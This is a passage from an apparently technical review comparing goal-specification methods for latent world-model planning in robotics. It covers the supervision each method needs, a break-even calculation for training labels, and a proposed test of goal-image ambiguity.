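Adding demonstrations to a goal image helped very little when the goal was nearby, but when it was farther away, planning almost always failed without them and succeeded reliably with them. The diffusion version still scored 76.2% from random starts when trained on only 200 carefully selected demonstrations. Some failures occurred when the disc drifted away from a subgoal that looked correct, and others when the predicted subgoal was poor or left out the disc.

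FF-JEPA needs no goal image when it runs because the demonstrations already define the task. Moving the block to a different target would require new demonstrations and a new latent planner, although the world model could stay the same.

This approach might handle a running clock well, because it predicts the subgoal from the current frame. The subgoal should therefore show the clock as it will be 25 steps later, at the end of a 25-step plan. Masip and colleagues did not test a scene with a clock. The demonstrations would also have to end at different clock readings. If the clock read 300 at the end of every one, they would leave the two users' tasks as ambiguous as the goal image does.

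### What each method needs, and when

The table leaves out the ordinary recordings of observations and actions.

| Method | Before anybody sets a task | When a person sets a task |
|---|---|---|
| Latent goal cost (Maes and colleagues) | Nothing more | Goal image |
| Temporal distance (Bai and Xiong) | Nothing more, since frame order supplies the labels | Goal image |
| Ranking adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | A success signal for each run, and a way to start near chosen goals | Goal image |
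| Decoded position (Singh) | Frames labelled with the position | Goal image |
| Loss on success quantities (Hara and Suzuki) | Recorded physical quantities | Goal image |
| ConfigWM (Shen and colleagues) | Cluttered images, text queries and matching clean images | Goal image and text query |
| Few-shot classifier (Xie and colleagues) | Labelled successes and failures from 122 tasks | Five success images |
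| VICE (Fu and colleagues) | Nothing more | Hundreds or thousands of success examples, and practice by the robot |
| Language head (Strohm and colleagues) | 40,000 simulated scenes with a sentence for each stage | One sentence, or one per stage |
| LAGO (Barbeau and colleagues) | 10,000 demonstrations labelled with language | One sentence |
| FF-JEPA (Masip and colleagues) | Nothing more | Successful demonstrations, from 200 to 8,318 in the experiments |

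Supervision in the middle column can serve many tasks, but only the kinds its builders anticipated. It is also much easier to produce in a simulator, where a program can draw 40,000 scenes with the objects in exactly the right places. With a real robot, a person would have to arrange the objects by hand.

### When is the extra supervision worth it?

Training supervision is worthwhile if it saves enough work on later tasks. If it requires $L$ labels once and saves $s$ labels per later task, it breaks even after $L/s$ tasks. The classifier of Xie and colleagues needed about 70 labelled images for each of its 122 training tasks, or about 8,500 labels. It then needs only five images for each new task. Training a separate classifier on 70 labelled images for each new task would take 65 more images per task, so the training supervision breaks even after about 130 tasks. The true number is probably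 lower, because a classifier trained from scratch on 70 images is unlikely to be as good.

The benefit also has to be measured in completed tasks. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) describes two learned scorers that ranked a fixed set of plans better than the usual objective did. One halved the gap between the chosen plan and the best available one, from 2.64 to 1.33, but neither raised planning success. Hara and Suzuki's paired trials are a better example to follow because they compare planning success with and without the extra supervision, although each version should have several training runs.

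Competing methods should also receive the same data wherever they can use it. Barbeau and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations that LAGO used. LAGO did much better on a grid world with obstacles (84% to 30% for goals ten steps away), but the imitation policy did better on OGBench-Cube at the two longest distances. Masip and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results don't show how much planning adds to the demonstrations.

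None of these experiments tests the ambiguity directly. A direct test would use pairs of tasks that share a start and a goal image, such as the flag and the clock, in scenes where no reachable outcome satisfies both. A planner that receives only the image behaves the same on both tasks, so its average success over the pair cannot exceed 50%. Any method that reliably scores above 50% must be using the extra information to tell the tasks apart.

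The same test should include scenes in which the pictured state is reachable. Planning in those scenes doesn't require knowing which task the user meant, so if extra supervision still raises success, it must be helping in some other way, for instance by improving the distance function.
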